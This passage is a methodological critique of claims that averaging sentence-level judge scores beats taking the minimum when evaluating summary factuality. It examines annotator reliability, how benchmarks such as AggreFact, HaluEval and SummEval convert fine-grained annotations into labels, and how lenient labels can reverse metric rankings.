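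The estimates also assume that the single annotator is always right. In *MiniCheck*, three researchers independently labelled 80 artificial examples, then settled their disagreements. On average, a researcher's original labels matched the final ones 85% of the time for one type of example and 88% for the other. If Zhang and colleagues' annotator was about as reliable, a good part of the measured "judge error" may be annotator error, and the true rates could be higher or lower.

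The thresholds in turn depend on treating sentences as independent, which is unrealistic because some summarisers make far more errors than others. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, found errors in 74% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries by one early system but in only 23% of those by a later one. In an extreme hypothetical case of such clustering, 80% of three-sentence summaries are entirely faithful and 20% are entirely wrong. If a judge errs on 10% of sentences, the mean of its sentence scores has a correlation of 0.88 with the labels, and the minimum has 0.59. Lenient and strict annotators would give identical labels because no summary is partly wrong, so the mean's advantage here does not come from lenient labelling.

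Another weakness of the model's prediction that the minimum should always win on DiverSumm and HaluEval is that it must depend on differences in summary length. For summaries of any single length, the mean overtakes the minimum as the judge's error rate approaches 50%. In the model, a short summary is more likely to be entirely faithful, and a judge is also more likely to accept all of its sentences, which helps the minimum. But HaluEval's consistent summaries are longer on average than its inconsistent ones (3.8 sentences versus 3.4).

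### Two benchmarks where the mean always won

The strongest results come from AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, but neither is a good test of how people judge whole summaries.

About 90% of the items in AggreFact-Other come from ExpertQA and RAGTruth, which contain generated answers. Zhang and colleagues kept items that their software split into at least two sentences. In the sample of 25 items, the software produced 61 "sentences", but the annotator marked 54% of them as unclear or as fragments. That left 28 usable sentences, about one per item. When an item has only one sentence, its minimum and mean scores are the same, so the comparison between minimum and mean may largely reflect how the judges treated fragments. Zhang and colleagues excluded the fragments from their error estimates but don't mention doing so for the correlations.

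Results for the maximum, which scores an item by its best sentence, support this explanation. Zhang and colleagues included it as a check and describe its correlations as consistently weaker. On AggreFact-Other, however, it beats the minimum for all five judges and the mean for two. Annotators are unlikely to have accepted items because one sentence was right. A simpler explanation is that the judges rejected harmless fragments, which lowers an item's minimum but not its maximum.

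*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) labelled summaries by their source, without human annotators. It took 10,000 CNN/DailyMail articles with their reference summaries and had ChatGPT write two plausible but false summaries of each article in different ways, then choose the more convincing one. The reference summary counts as consistent and the chosen ChatGPT summary as inconsistent. People labelled only a separate set of 5,000 answers to general questions.

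The errors that Zhang and colleagues confirmed in HaluEval's "consistent" summaries are errors in the reference summaries, which nobody had checked for this benchmark. These references often contain links and teasers for other articles. HaluEval's labels therefore break the rule that any error makes a summary inconsistent, but they are not evidence of how annotators behave.

### The result under a different measure

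The proof concerns Pearson correlation. Zhang and colleagues' appendix also reports ROC-AUC, which ignores the distances between scores, and repeats the tests with graded scores. This table shows for how many of the five judges the mean beats the minimum:

| Benchmark | Pearson, yes or no | Pearson, graded | ROC-AUC, graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3 | 4 | 1, with 1 tie |
| AggreFact-Other | 5 | 5 | 1 |
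| DiverSumm | 3 | 2 | 1, with 1 tie |
| HaluEval | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With graded scores and ROC-AUC, the mean wins consistently only on HaluEval, the benchmark without human labels. On AggreFact-Other, the minimum wins for four judges. If annotators were mostly averaging, the mean should also tend to order the summaries better, but it usually doesn't on the three benchmarks with human labels. These results do not disprove the theorem, which implies nothing about ROC-AUC.

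### What annotators had to judge

Many of the labels did not start as one person's verdict on a whole summary. The benchmarks often collected more detailed annotations and converted them into a single label afterwards. Zhang and colleagues list these conversions for AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm:

| Dataset | Items | What people recorded | When the summary counts as consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 399 | A rating from 1 to 5 for the whole summary | Every expert gave a 5 |
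| CLIFF | 300 | Errors marked word by word | No marked errors |
| FRANK | 250 | A verdict on each sentence | Most annotators found no error |
| Polytope | 68 | Marked errors with types | No errors of the selected types |
| arXiv and GovReport | 293 | The share of consistent sentences | Most annotators found every sentence consistent |
| MultiNews and QMSum | 180 | A rating from 1 to 5 for the whole summary | A rating of 5 |
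| ChemSumm | 90 | Expert judgements of errors | Most annotators gave the top score |

Only 579 of these 1,580 items were clearly labeled by rating the whole summary. For most of the others, annotators recorded errors in smaller parts, and the benchmark's makers then applied the conjunctive rule. Annotators working this way can overlook an error, but they have little opportunity to excuse it because the other sentences are right. Zhang and colleagues do not report separate correlations for the two groups, although comparing them would better test their hypothesis.

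The same annotations can produce different labels depending on how they are converted. For FRANK, Laban and colleagues count a summary as consistent if most annotators found no error in it. *TRUE* (2022), another benchmark that combines existing datasets, takes a majority vote on each sentence and then requires every sentence to pass. If three annotators each flag a different sentence, the summary is inconsistent under the first rule because all three found an error, but consistent under the second because only one annotator flagged each of those sentences.

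The instructions also leave room for partial credit. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) told annotators that a consistent summary contains only statements that the source entails, which is the conjunctive rule. But it also asked them to "penalize" summaries with invented facts on a scale from 1 to 5. An annotator who finds one small error among many correct statements can therefore follow the instructions and still give a 4. The conversion accepts only 5s, which restores the conjunctive rule if the annotator noticed the error.

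Agreement in that study was low at first. Across the four rated qualities, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 for the crowd workers and 0.41 for the three experts. The experts' alpha rose to 0.71 after they reviewed their largest disagreements, but they could see each other's scores while doing so. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of LLM-based Evaluations under Perturbations* (2024) reports 0.80 for consistency alone, the highest of the four qualities.

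The crowd workers' scores were almost uncorrelated with the experts'. They gave one repetitive but accurate summary an average of 3.2 for consistency, while the experts gave it 5.0. The researchers suspect that the workers' impression of overall quality influenced all their scores. This effect is similar to the mechanism Zhang and colleagues propose, but the benchmark labels use only the experts' ratings.

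Pagnoni and colleagues tried whole-summary ratings in a pilot study and abandoned them, partly because annotators agreed less on them than on single sentences. In the main study, annotators saw the whole summary but judged one sentence at a time. They had to pass a test first, and the researchers kept checking their work with artificial errors. Fleiss' kappa was 0.58, and 91% of individual verdicts matched the majority. On a sample of 20 summaries, the majority agreed closely with an expert (0.86).

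*Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) simplified the task further by having annotators judge one sentence from each summary, shown with the nine most similar sentences from the source. This measures how often a random summary sentence is right, but it doesn't definitively show whether a whole summary is free of errors.

Smaller units do not guarantee agreement, as figures compiled by Tang and colleagues show:

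| Dataset | Annotators | Unit | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 5 crowd workers and 3 experts | Whole summary | 0.70 |
| QAGS | 3 crowd workers | Sentence | 0.34 on XSum, 0.51 on CNN/DailyMail |
| CLIFF | 2 experts | Word | 0.35 on XSum, 0.45 on CNN/DailyMail |
| XSumFaith | 3 trained annotators | Marked words | 0.80 |

When Tang and colleagues merged several datasets, they found 100 summaries whose labels conflicted between datasets. For 98 of them, the conflict was between FRANK and XSumFaith, which share only summaries of XSum articles. Each of these summaries is one sentence long, so averaging over sentences cannot explain the conflicts.

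### What agreement with the labels rewards

Even if oversight explains more of the missed errors than averaging does, lenient labels can mislead anyone comparing metrics. Suppose a test set has 100 summaries of ten sentences each. Sixty have no errors, 20 have one wrong sentence and 20 have six. Two metrics use the same perfect sentence judge. One rejects a summary if any sentence is wrong, and the other rejects it if the mean falls below 0.5. These are their balanced accuracies under strict labels and under labels that accept the summaries with one error:

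| Metric | Strict labels | Lenient labels |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong sentence | 100% | 87.5% |
| Mean below 0.5 | 75% | 100% |

The lenient labels reverse the ranking of the two metrics, although both have the same information about every sentence. The metric that now ranks first fails to flag any of the 20 summaries that have a single error. It agrees more with people because it accepts the same errors that they accepted.

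Some evaluations explicitly average the human labels, which favours metrics that also average. To compare metrics, Pagnoni and colleagues average the sentence verdicts into a score from 0 to 1 for each summary and measure how well each metric correlates with it. This is reasonable for measuring how much of a summary is wrong, and they argue that the number of errors affects how factual a text seems. But a high correlation doesn't show that a metric can find a single error in a summary.

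Lenient labels probably do not explain most of the earlier evidence for using the mean. The mean beat the minimum in Laban and colleagues' benchmark, but only one of its six datasets relies on ratings of whole summaries. Noise in the sentence scores is the more likely reason for that result.

Checking labels by hand is feasible if models first narrow down which ones to check. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) selected items where a model disagreed with the human label and other models rated the first model's reasoning as sound. This reduced 1,749 items from fact-checking benchmarks to 344 for people to review. The method can't find errors that both the annotators and the models missed, so people also need to check a random sample of the remaining items. For a metric meant to enforce the rule that any error counts, the most useful result would be the share of single-error summaries it catches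 at a fixed false alarm rate, reported separately for short and long summaries.
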